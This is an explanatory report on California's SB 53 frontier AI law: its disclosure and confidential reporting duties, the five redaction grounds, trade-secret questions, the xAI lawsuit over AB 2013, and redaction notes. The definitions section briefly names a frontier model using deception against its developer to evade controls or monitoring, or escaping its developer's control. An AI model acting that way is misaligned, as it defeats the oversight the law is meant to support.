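# Redactions and confidential reports under California's frontier AI law, SB 53

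## What SB 53 publishes and what it keeps confidential

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its number in the state Senate, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It requires the developers of these models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Developers post safety documents on their websites, though they may first redact, or remove, some of the information they would otherwise have to publish. Developers and some of their employees also make confidential reports to the authorities. The act exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to inspect the records of state and local agencies.

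Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, described it as the first legislation of its kind in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 tries to carry out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which examined the new bill, called its approach "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025). The act sets no safety standard that models must meet. Developers have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, and the state relies on those explanations being public.

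*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. On 18 November 2026, Newsom put forward recommendations for California to set baseline safety standards itself and expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For now, developers' duties are those in the 2025 act.

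### Whom and what the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the terms used here, most of them in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general use, and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later training such as fine-tuning.

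A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started training one with the intention of using that much computing power. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face civil penalties for breaking them, of up to $1 million per violation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

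Nearly all the documents concern *catastrophic risk*, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
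- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Many common concerns about AI, such as biased hiring tools and ordinary fraud, are therefore outside the scope of these documents.

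A *critical safety incident* is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
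- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke that behavior.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Stealing a model's weights would not by itself meet the definition if no one was injured as a result.

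### The six flows of information

The act creates or regulates six kinds of document. In the table, *OES* is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives confidential reports. A *covered employee* is a frontier developer's employee who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When | Redaction | Public access |
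|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Everyone, on the developer's website | Standing duty; review at least once a year; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | Allowed | Yes, except for redacted text |
| Transparency report | Any frontier developer; large ones must include more | Everyone, on the developer's website | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Allowed | Yes, except for redacted text |
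| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives OES in writing | No provision for it | No; exempt from the Public Records Act |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | OES; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Developers: within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No provision for it | No; exempt from the Public Records Act |
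| Covered employee report | Covered employee | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate | At any time | No provision for it | No; exempt from the Public Records Act |
| Yearly anonymized reports | OES on incidents; the Attorney General on covered employee reports | The Legislature and the Governor | Every year from 1 January 2027 | The agencies must leave out sensitive information | Yes, on the agencies' websites |

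When a developer "publishes documents" under section 22757.12, it may make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets (valuable information that a company takes care to keep secret), its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The section has no equivalent permission for what a developer sends to OES. The state still may not see everything, because the developer decides what goes into its internal-use summary.

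Internal-use summaries exist because the public documents leave a gap. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months, to write code or do research, without publishing a transparency report on it. The company's framework must describe in general how it handles the risks of internal use, but its findings from assessing those risks go to OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public.

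Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation for reporting concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The definitions for employees, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, are slightly broader than those for developers. They cover foundation models in general, with no computing threshold, and they count a theft of model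 weights as a critical safety incident even if it leads only to property damage.

OES and the Attorney General may share confidential incident reports and covered employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks of doing so. The provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries.

The yearly reports are the only planned way for information reported confidentially to reach the public. They will contain anonymized and aggregated information and will go to the Legislature and the Governor. Anyone should be able to read them, because the act requires the agencies to submit them under a general rule on reports to the Legislature. That rule, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, requires a state agency to post such a report on its own website. The state's register of agency reports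 lists 1 January 2027 as the first due date for both the OES report (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) and the Attorney General's (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

OES must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Internal-use summaries can also be left out of these publications. The act does not require even an aggregate account of what large developers have said about the risks of their internal models.

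### What the published documents must contain

A frontier AI framework is about a company and its procedures. The large frontier developer has to write it, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it, so a promise in the framework binds the company that made it. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
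2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations, depending on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and test whether the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
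7. securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff actually follow these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute requires only that a developer's document "describes" its subjects, and largely leaves the level of detail to the developer. For example, it allows several tiers of thresholds but does not set the level of any tier. Two companies could cover all ten subjects and still publish documents that differ greatly in how useful they are to a reader.

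A transparency report is about one model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must include seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

There is little here that a company would want to hide, and most of it would appear in ordinary product documentation. The more sensitive material is in what large frontier developers must add, which is a summary of each of the following:

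- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out on the model under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to fulfill the framework for this model.

Instead of issuing a separate document, a developer can put the required information in a system card or model card, the longer technical description that AI companies often publish with a new model. The act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not the assessments themselves. A developer that redacts a transparency report is therefore removing information from a text it has already condensed.

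The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement does not violate these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

### The reasons the Legislature gave

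SB 53 opens with the Legislature's findings. The Legislature thought a mandate necessary because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It found that mandatory reporting would give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, and that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. In the last finding, it declares its intent to "create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

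On incidents, the findings emphasize informing the government. Developers should report them promptly so that public authorities know about emerging dangers and can monitor, assess and respond to them.

When a statute limits the public's right of access to government writings, the California Constitution requires the Legislature to identify the interest that the limit protects and the need to protect it. Section 6 of SB 53 does this in one sentence, which covers incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and covered employee reports. The Legislature found that these reports may include details whose release "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The sentence does not mention trade secrets, which are the first permitted ground for redaction. The exemption from public disclosure covers each report as a whole, although the Legislature found only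 that the reports may contain such details.

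## Deciding what may be redacted

Under section 22757.12(f)(1) of SB 53, developers may make only the redactions "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. Each developer decides what to redact from its own documents without needing permission, and the act does not provide for any official to check the removed text before publication. If a large frontier developer removes too much, the Attorney General can sue it for failing to publish a compliant document.

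### Who may redact, and from which documents

Every frontier developer may redact the documents it publishes under the law, but smaller ones will rarely need to, because they have to publish little that is sensitive. Large developers can redact their frontier AI frameworks, the justifications they publish when they change a framework, and the risk summaries in their transparency reports.

A company may publish the required information in a system card that also contains material the act does not require, such as scores on coding tests. It can leave out the extra material for any reason, but whether it can redact parts of that material as freely is less clear. The act permits redactions to "those documents", which could mean the whole system card or only the parts that the act requires. On the broader reading, the company must justify every redaction on one of the five grounds and publish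 a note explaining it. A cautious developer would assume the broader reading or delete the optional passage.

The word "may" makes redaction optional, so a company can publish its own trade secrets. If another law forbids publication, the company must redact, and the last of the five grounds lets it do so without violating SB 53.

### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 does not define "trade secret", so a court would probably start with California's general definition, in section 3426.1(d) of the Civil Code. Many kinds of information can qualify, including a formula, a method or a compilation of data, if they meet two conditions. The information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is not generally known to the public or to other people who could profit from it. Its owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Federal law has much the same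 conditions, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Whether information meets them depends heavily on the facts, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026).

Four kinds of information are likely to cause most of the arguments under SB 53: evaluation results, capability thresholds, training methods and safeguard designs.

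Evaluation results are usually a weak candidate for redaction as trade secrets. A score describes what a model can do, and outsiders can often measure that once the model is on sale. A bad result should not count as a trade secret just because hiding it has economic value by keeping customers from leaving, since the same argument would cover any bad news about any product. The act also specifically requires a summary of the results, and that requirement would have almost no effect if a developer could remove all of them as trade secrets. The claim is stronger when the results reveal how the company built the model. For example, a table comparing scores before and after each stage of training could show a rival which stage was worth copying and which one failed, so the rival would save money by not trying the failed one.

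The case for redacting capability thresholds is weaker still. A threshold is the point at which a company has promised to do something, such as add safeguards or delay a release. A competitor that reads it learns about the company's policy but very little about how to build a model. The major developers were also publishing frameworks before SB 53 required it, so it is harder to argue that a typical threshold derives its value from secrecy.

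Training methods are the strongest candidate for trade secret protection. A technique that produces a better model with less computing power is valuable for as long as competitors lack it. But the company must also have protected the technique. The claim may fail if its researchers have described the technique at a conference, or if the company has told outside evaluators who had no duty to keep it confidential. Few frameworks need to discuss training methods in detail, so this claim may not matter often.

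Whether a safeguard design is a trade secret depends on the level of detail. Many companies use a second AI system to screen a model's answers for dangerous content, and a developer's use of one is hardly a secret. The data and settings behind a particular screening system could be a trade secret if they cost a lot to develop and competitors would like to have them. Often, though, the developer will be more worried that someone will use the details to get around the safeguard. That concern supports redacting them to protect public safety, which the developer can do even if the design has no commercial value.

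### Applying the five grounds

The table gives examples for each ground, based on the wording of the act rather than on decisions by a court or the Attorney General.

| Ground | Plainly qualifies | Plainly does not | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's trade secrets | An unpublished training technique that cuts computing costs | An embarrassing score on a test of biological risk | The questions in a test that was expensive to write |
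| The developer's cybersecurity | The location of an unrepaired flaw in the servers that hold model weights | The fact that only some employees can reach the weights | The date by which the company expects to meet its own security standard |
| Public safety | A prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards against weapons questions | The fact that outside testers found weaknesses, with no account of how | The share of attacks that still succeed |
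| National security of the United States | Classified details of a test run with a federal agency | A model's ability to do ordinary office work | A technical advance that the company says keeps the United States ahead of China |
| Compliance with federal or state law | A private individual's medical details, where privacy law forbids publishing them | A company policy of not discussing its suppliers | Information that a business partner supplied under a confidentiality agreement |

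Developers have a good non-commercial reason to hide test questions. If the questions become public, they can end up in the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. But keeping a test reliable is not one of the five grounds for redaction. The developer would have to argue that the questions are a trade secret, or that publishing them would endanger the public, either by teaching something dangerous or by spoiling a test that people rely on for their safety. I expect the public-safety argument would succeed for a biological-weapons test, but I am less sure it would for a test of whether a model deceives its developer.

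A developer may redact information on cybersecurity grounds only to protect its own systems. Readers can use a target date for better security to judge whether the company is taking the problem seriously, but thieves could also learn from it how long the weaker security will last. The developer could publish the standard it is working toward and remove the date. It would be harder to justify removing both, because a framework has to describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights.

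Public safety is the broadest ground for redaction, since nearly every fact about catastrophic risk bears on it. Suppose a developer reports that one attack in fifty still gets past its model's safeguards. An attacker who reads this learns that repeated attempts may succeed. Customers, researchers and officials learn that the safeguards are weaker than they may have thought, and can press the company to improve them. Publication can therefore protect the public as well as endanger it, but the act does not require developers to weigh one effect against the other. A bare failure rate gives an attacker little practical help, so the better view is that it should stay in. A description of the attacks that work would help an attacker more, so the case for redacting it is stronger.

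A broad reading of national security would let a company remove almost any technical detail that might help a foreign competitor, because many people regard American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The company would not have to show that the detail had economic value or had been kept secret. The Legislature wrote a separate ground for trade secrets, which suggests that a commercial advantage should have to meet the trade-secret test. The act does not require a developer to get a federal agency's opinion before redacting for national security, although such an opinion would make the redaction easier to defend.

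The last hard case is information that belongs to a third party. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that developers often license proprietary information and promise not to disclose it. Section 22757.12(f)(1) protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which does not obviously include a supplier's. A confidentiality agreement is also a contract, not a federal or state law that the developer must comply with. But the developer can reasonably argue that redaction may be necessary to comply with trade-secret law, which can make a company liable for disclosing a secret it received in confidence. This argument covers only the supplier's actual trade secrets, not everything that a broadly written agreement labels confidential.

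### What "necessary" could require

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of these interests or to comply with another law. SB 53 does not define the word, and its meaning appears to be untested. On a loose reading, a redaction is necessary if it is a reasonable way to reduce a risk. A strict reading would require the developer to show that publication would do real harm and that a smaller redaction would not prevent it.

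The wording of the act somewhat supports the strict reading. The Legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and its main stated purpose is transparency. The act also requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as the concerns behind it permit, so they may withhold details from the explanation only where those concerns require it. It would be odd to apply a looser standard to the redaction itself. But the Legislature left the first decision to the developer, and judges may hesitate to overrule a company's engineers about what would help an attacker.

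If the strict reading is right, a developer should remove a figure and not the paragraph around it. For example, in the sentence "Our filters stopped 98% of attempts, and most of the failures involved technique X," the developer can redact the name of the technique on public-safety grounds but should leave in the 98%. Sometimes rewording is better than redacting. A company that cannot give the exact number of people with access to its model weights might be able to say "fewer than fifty". Redacting a fact does not protect it if it is already in last year's system card.

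The word "necessary" limits trade-secret redactions less than redactions on the other grounds. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so redacting a genuine one is nearly always necessary to protect it. Most disputes about these redactions will be over whether the information is a trade secret, and "necessary" will mainly limit how much of the surrounding text the developer may also redact.

A redaction can also stop being necessary. Once a company has repaired a security flaw, for example, it may no longer have a reason to hide that the flaw existed. The act does not expressly require anyone to restore redacted text. But a developer must review its frontier AI framework every year, and an old redaction would be hard to defend in a new version if the reason for it had gone. The act provides less basis for a duty to restore text in a transparency report, because each report is tied to the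 release of one model.

### Leaving information out without redacting it

When a developer redacts a document, readers can see that something is missing, and the developer has to explain the redaction and keep the original. None of this applies if the developer never writes the information into the document. SB 53 gives developers considerable latitude to leave information out, because a framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" the subjects it covers and a transparency report has to contain "summaries".

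A company could write in its framework, "We test our models for biological risk before release and strengthen their safeguards where the results call for it." This sentence mentions both assessment and mitigation and has no redactions, but it tells the reader almost nothing. The company has little legal incentive to say more. It can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so a precise promise carries more risk than a vague one.

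Another California law, AB 2013, provides some evidence of how companies respond to a duty to summarize. It requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and does not have SB 53's redaction clause. Sokhansanj found that the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic posted under it were high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. Both companies were able to leave out details without redacting anything.

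Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the required contents set a minimum. A large developer's framework must cover all ten subjects. One is how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, and a framework that never explains what those thresholds are has arguably not covered it. In a transparency report, the assessments and "the results of those assessments" are separate items, so a company that writes only "we completed all the tests in our framework" has summarized the assessments but left out the results. These requirements stop a developer from skipping a subject or a result, but they do not settle how much detail the developer must give.

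The other possible limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should work well against selective reporting. If a model passed one biological-risk test and failed another, a company that mentions only the pass has probably violated the ban, unless it can show that it acted reasonably and in good faith. But the ban applies to statements, and a text that is vague throughout may not give a false impression of anything in particular. Even together, the two limits make it much less risky for a company to tell readers very little than to deceive them.

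### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer has drafted the following passage for its framework. The company and facts are invented, and the letters A to E stand for details the real text would give.

> (1) A model crosses our biological threshold if it gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. (2) We compare novices who use the model with novices who use only a search engine, and the model crosses the threshold if its users score at least twice as high. (3) The test focuses on A, B and C, the steps where novices most often fail. (4) Users of our newest model scored 1.8 times as high, which is closer to the threshold than any earlier model came. (5) An automated system trained by method D grades the answers. (6) We will not release a model that crosses the threshold until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards.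 (7) Two employees must approve every transfer of unreleased model weights. (8) At data center E, one employee can still approve a transfer alone, and we will correct this by June.

On the strict reading of "necessary", the company could decide as follows:

| Sentence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish | The framework must describe the company's thresholds, and this general definition gives no useful help to a rival or an attacker. |
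| 2 | Publish, including the figure | Without "twice as high", readers could not compare later results with the threshold. |
| 3 | Remove A, B and C | Public safety: the names would show an attacker which steps to get help with. |
| 4 | Publish | The result is uncomfortable for the company, but none of the five grounds covers embarrassment. |
| 5 | Remove D | Trade secret, if the method is valuable and the company has kept it secret. Readers still learn that a machine grades the test. |
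| 6 | Publish | This is a commitment that the company must keep, and outsiders cannot check it if they cannot read it. |
| 7 | Publish | Requiring two approvals is a general precaution, and knowing about it does not help anyone get around it. |
| 8 | Remove E and "by June" | Cybersecurity: the details would tell a thief where to go and how long the weakness will last. |

The redaction in sentence 3 prevents outside biologists from judging whether the company is testing the right steps. The company could partly fix this by naming a broad category of steps, if it can do so safely.

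Sentence 4 shows how much easier it is to omit something than to redact it. The company has no grounds to redact the score. It could still delete the whole sentence before publication, because a framework has to describe an approach but doesn't have to include the latest results. The company would then have to summarize the result in the transparency report for the new model.

If the company deleted sentence 8, readers would be left with sentence 7's claim that two employees approve every transfer, which is untrue at one data center. If the difference is material, the company would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. To avoid this, it can publish sentence 8 without the details or qualify sentence 7 with "at most of our sites". Either choice reveals that a weak site exists. If the company thought even this was too dangerous to reveal, it could redact both sentences,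 but it would have to explain convincingly how a thief could use such a general fact.

### xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013

The closest court test of these trade-secret arguments concerns AB 2013, the training-data law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53, and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers' summaries must address twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

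xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. (The company has since become SpaceXAI.) It made three constitutional claims, which it set out in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

- The state would be taking the company's property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, by forcing it to publish trade secrets about its datasets.
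- The law compels the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague, because it does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail developers must give.

xAI argued that good training data gives a developer its competitive edge and that the disclosures would hand rivals "a roadmap". Consumers, in its view, care much more about how a model performs than about technical details of its data. The day after it sued, the company posted a limited disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It maintained that full compliance would require more, as PPC Land reported.

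On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. But he found that xAI had standing to sue, because it had complied only in part and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

The property claim failed at this stage because xAI's allegations were too general. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from what people in the field already know. According to PPC Land, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned data in a distinctive way. It had also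 acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets.

xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal reasoned that a law making a company speak directly to the public normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, unless the speech is commercial. The judge thought that these disclosures probably were commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and so applied a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. Under it, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The evidence on that last point was still thin. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, the judge concluded, but had not shown that it was likely to. The vagueness claim also needed a fuller record, and it did not help xAI that its own complaint used the word "dataset" throughout without apparent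 difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief, as summarized in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that the state had relied only on "consumer curiosity", which is not a sufficient interest. California replied that its lawyers were defending a requirement for high-level descriptions, and that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The district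 court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

The property claim matters least for SB 53 because developers can redact their trade secrets and so aren't forced to publish them. Sokhansanj describes the redaction clause as a "safety valve" that reduces the state's exposure to such claims, though it may also undercut some of the law's transparency. Timing also helps the state, because a property claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and developers have known about SB 53's requirements since September 2025. A conflict could still arise if the Attorney General challenged a redaction and the company insisted that the removed text was a trade secret.

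Bernal's ruling suggests that a company in such a dispute would have to say what was distinctive about its methods, not simply call them proprietary. The comparison is imperfect because xAI was asking a court for emergency relief and had to show that it would probably win. In an action over a redaction, the Attorney General would be suing, and SB 53 does not specify who would have to prove that the redaction was necessary.

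The redaction clause does not resolve the free-speech claim, because a company that objects to writing a safety framework at all gains little from being allowed to redact parts of it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for the company in that lawsuit could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a ruling on property or vagueness would probably endanger them less. The documents published under SB 53 are also direct statements to the public, and Bernal thought strict scrutiny was the starting point for that kind of disclosure. They may be harder to classify as commercial speech than a summary of training data, since their main purpose is to inform people about catastrophic risk, not to help them choose a product. But preventing mass deaths is a far stronger reason to require disclosure than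 consumer curiosity, and California could rely on it whichever test the courts apply.

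## Describing, justifying and keeping what was removed

Section 22757.12(f)(2) of SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document to describe the character of the redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description and justification together form a published explanation of what kind of information is missing and why. The act doesn't name this explanation, so this report calls it a redaction note. Readers have little else to judge the redaction by, because they can't see the removed text.

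### What the duties require

SB 53 does not define the "character" of a redaction. The natural meaning is the kind of information removed, such as a test method, a supplier's name or a figure. A developer that writes only "text removed" discloses a redaction without describing its character.

Naming a ground such as "trade secret" is probably not enough to justify a redaction. The developer should also explain how publication would harm the interest that the ground protects. The act uses the word "justification" earlier in the same section, where a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish "a justification for that modification", and a one-word label would hardly satisfy that requirement.

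The developer has to include the note in "any published version of the document", including each new version that still contains the redaction. A letter to the Attorney General would not meet this requirement.

The act is less clear about whether every redaction needs its own note. It refers to "the redaction", which suggests one explanation for each. But under California's usual rules for reading statutes, the singular includes the plural, and the Legislature could have written "each redaction" if it meant that. Using one note for several similar redactions seems harmless if the description and the reason fit them all. A single note for very different redactions is harder to defend, because readers cannot tell which reason applies to which redaction.

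A redacted document without a proper note is arguably not "a compliant document", so the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a large developer that publishes one. The duty to retain the unredacted text, however, may have no penalty of its own. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework, but it does not list destroying the unredacted text too early. The state could argue that a document stops being compliant when its full text is destroyed, but that is a strained reading. Courts can punish a company under other law for destroying evidence during a lawsuit, though that may come too late.

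### How far a note can shrink

The developer has to describe and justify a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Without this qualifier, a company that redacts the location of a data center with weak security might have to publish a note reading "we removed the name of the site where one employee can copy the model weights alone", which would give a thief much of what the redaction was meant to hide.

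The wording also limits the qualifier. Only the concern behind the redaction can justify a less complete description, so a developer that removes a training method as a trade secret cannot keep the description vague to avoid alarming its customers. The developer must also describe the redaction as fully as that concern allows. The qualifier comes before the words about retention, so it most naturally does not apply to them, and the developer has to keep the information however dangerous it is.

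How much a note can reveal depends on the ground for the redaction. A note about a trade secret can usually be fairly full, since a competitor gains little from learning that a missing paragraph describes how the company filters its training data. The exception is when naming the subject would reveal the secret, for example when the company uses a technique that rivals have all assumed does not work. A note about an unrepaired security flaw may have to be very short at first, but the company can add detail after repairing the flaw. Federal law may forbid nearly any description of classified information.

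The text of the act would let a developer omit the note entirely if merely admitting that something was missing would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. Federal agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. But such cases should be very rare under SB 53, because the developer chooses where to put the note. If a mark beside a sentence about data-center security might reveal too much, the developer could instead put a line at the front of a long framework giving only the number of passages removed and the grounds, which would reveal almost nothing about where they were. A developer that deleted text without a note would have to explain why even that line was dangerous.

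Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a simpler standard for a federal transparency law. Companies would have to identify and justify their redactions "briefly", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Under SB 53, a developer can shorten its note only to leave out what it can't safely reveal.

### Three notes for one redaction

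Sentence 3 of the earlier worked example was "The test focuses on A, B and C, the steps where novices most often fail." The developer removed A, B and C to protect public safety. The table gives three invented notes that the developer could publish.

| Quality | Note | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | "We have redacted certain confidential and sensitive information from this document." | Only that something is missing. Neither "confidential" nor "sensitive" is a ground in the act, and readers cannot connect the note to this passage. |
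| Adequate | "Section 4: we removed the names of the steps in making a biological weapon that our test covers. Naming them would endanger public safety by showing an attacker where to seek help." | Whether the act allows the ground, whether the reason fits the information, and whether the company has already named the steps elsewhere. |
| Good | "Section 4, second paragraph: we removed the names of three steps in making a biological weapon. Novices most often fail at these steps, so naming them would endanger public safety by showing an attacker where to seek help. All three concern production, not obtaining materials. We removed no result, threshold or commitment. This redaction first appeared on 15 January 2026, and we will reconsider it at each annual review." | Everything in the row above, and also whether the test ignores a whole stage of the work, whether a later document mentions a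 result that should have been here, and how long the company has kept the redaction. |

The good note probably exceeds the legal minimum, since the act does not require a history of the redaction or a promise to reconsider it. Its most valuable sentence for most readers is "We removed no result, threshold or commitment", which rules out the redactions most likely to hide bad news. That sentence also creates a legal risk for the company, because it could breach the ban on materially false statements if it were untrue. A vague note carries almost no such risk, so a cautious lawyer may prefer it.

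Even with the good note, readers must take the company's word that A, B and C are the steps where novices fail and that the test covers them well.

### Comparison with a Vaughn index

American courts have dealt with a similar problem under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency but allows the agency to withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions. A requester who sues has to argue about text that only the agency has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., addressed this by requiring the agency to list what it was withholding and give an exemption and a reason for each item. Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index.

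The good note above would make a fair entry in one because it identifies the passage, describes its contents without revealing them, names the ground for removing it and explains why that ground applies. The inadequate note resembles the blanket claims that the court rejected.

The main difference between a Vaughn index and a redaction note under SB 53 is what a reader who doubts them can do. An agency normally supports its index with a sworn statement and has to prove that the exemption applies. The requester can contest any entry, and the judge can read the withheld text in private. An SB 53 note is unsworn, the act gives readers no procedure for challenging it, and only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. But the note must be there as soon as the document goes online, while a requester usually has to go to court to get a Vaughn index.

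### When the five years end

The developer must retain the unredacted information "for five years", but the act does not specify when the period begins. Suppose a developer publishes its framework on 15 January 2026 with one passage redacted, and publishes a new version after each annual review. The passage is still redacted in the versions of 15 January 2027 and 2028, but the version of 15 January 2029 restores it.

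| The five years run from | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | 15 January 2026 | 15 January 2031 |
| Publication of the last version that hides the passage | 15 January 2028 | 15 January 2033 |

The 2028 version also stays online as the current framework until 15 January 2029. A very cautious developer might count the five years from that day and keep the passage until 15 January 2034.

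The choice matters more if the developer never restores the text. If the period is counted from first publication, the developer could destroy the passage in January 2031 while it was still redacted from the framework then in force. If the passage contained a commitment, the Attorney General might be unable to establish what the company had promised.

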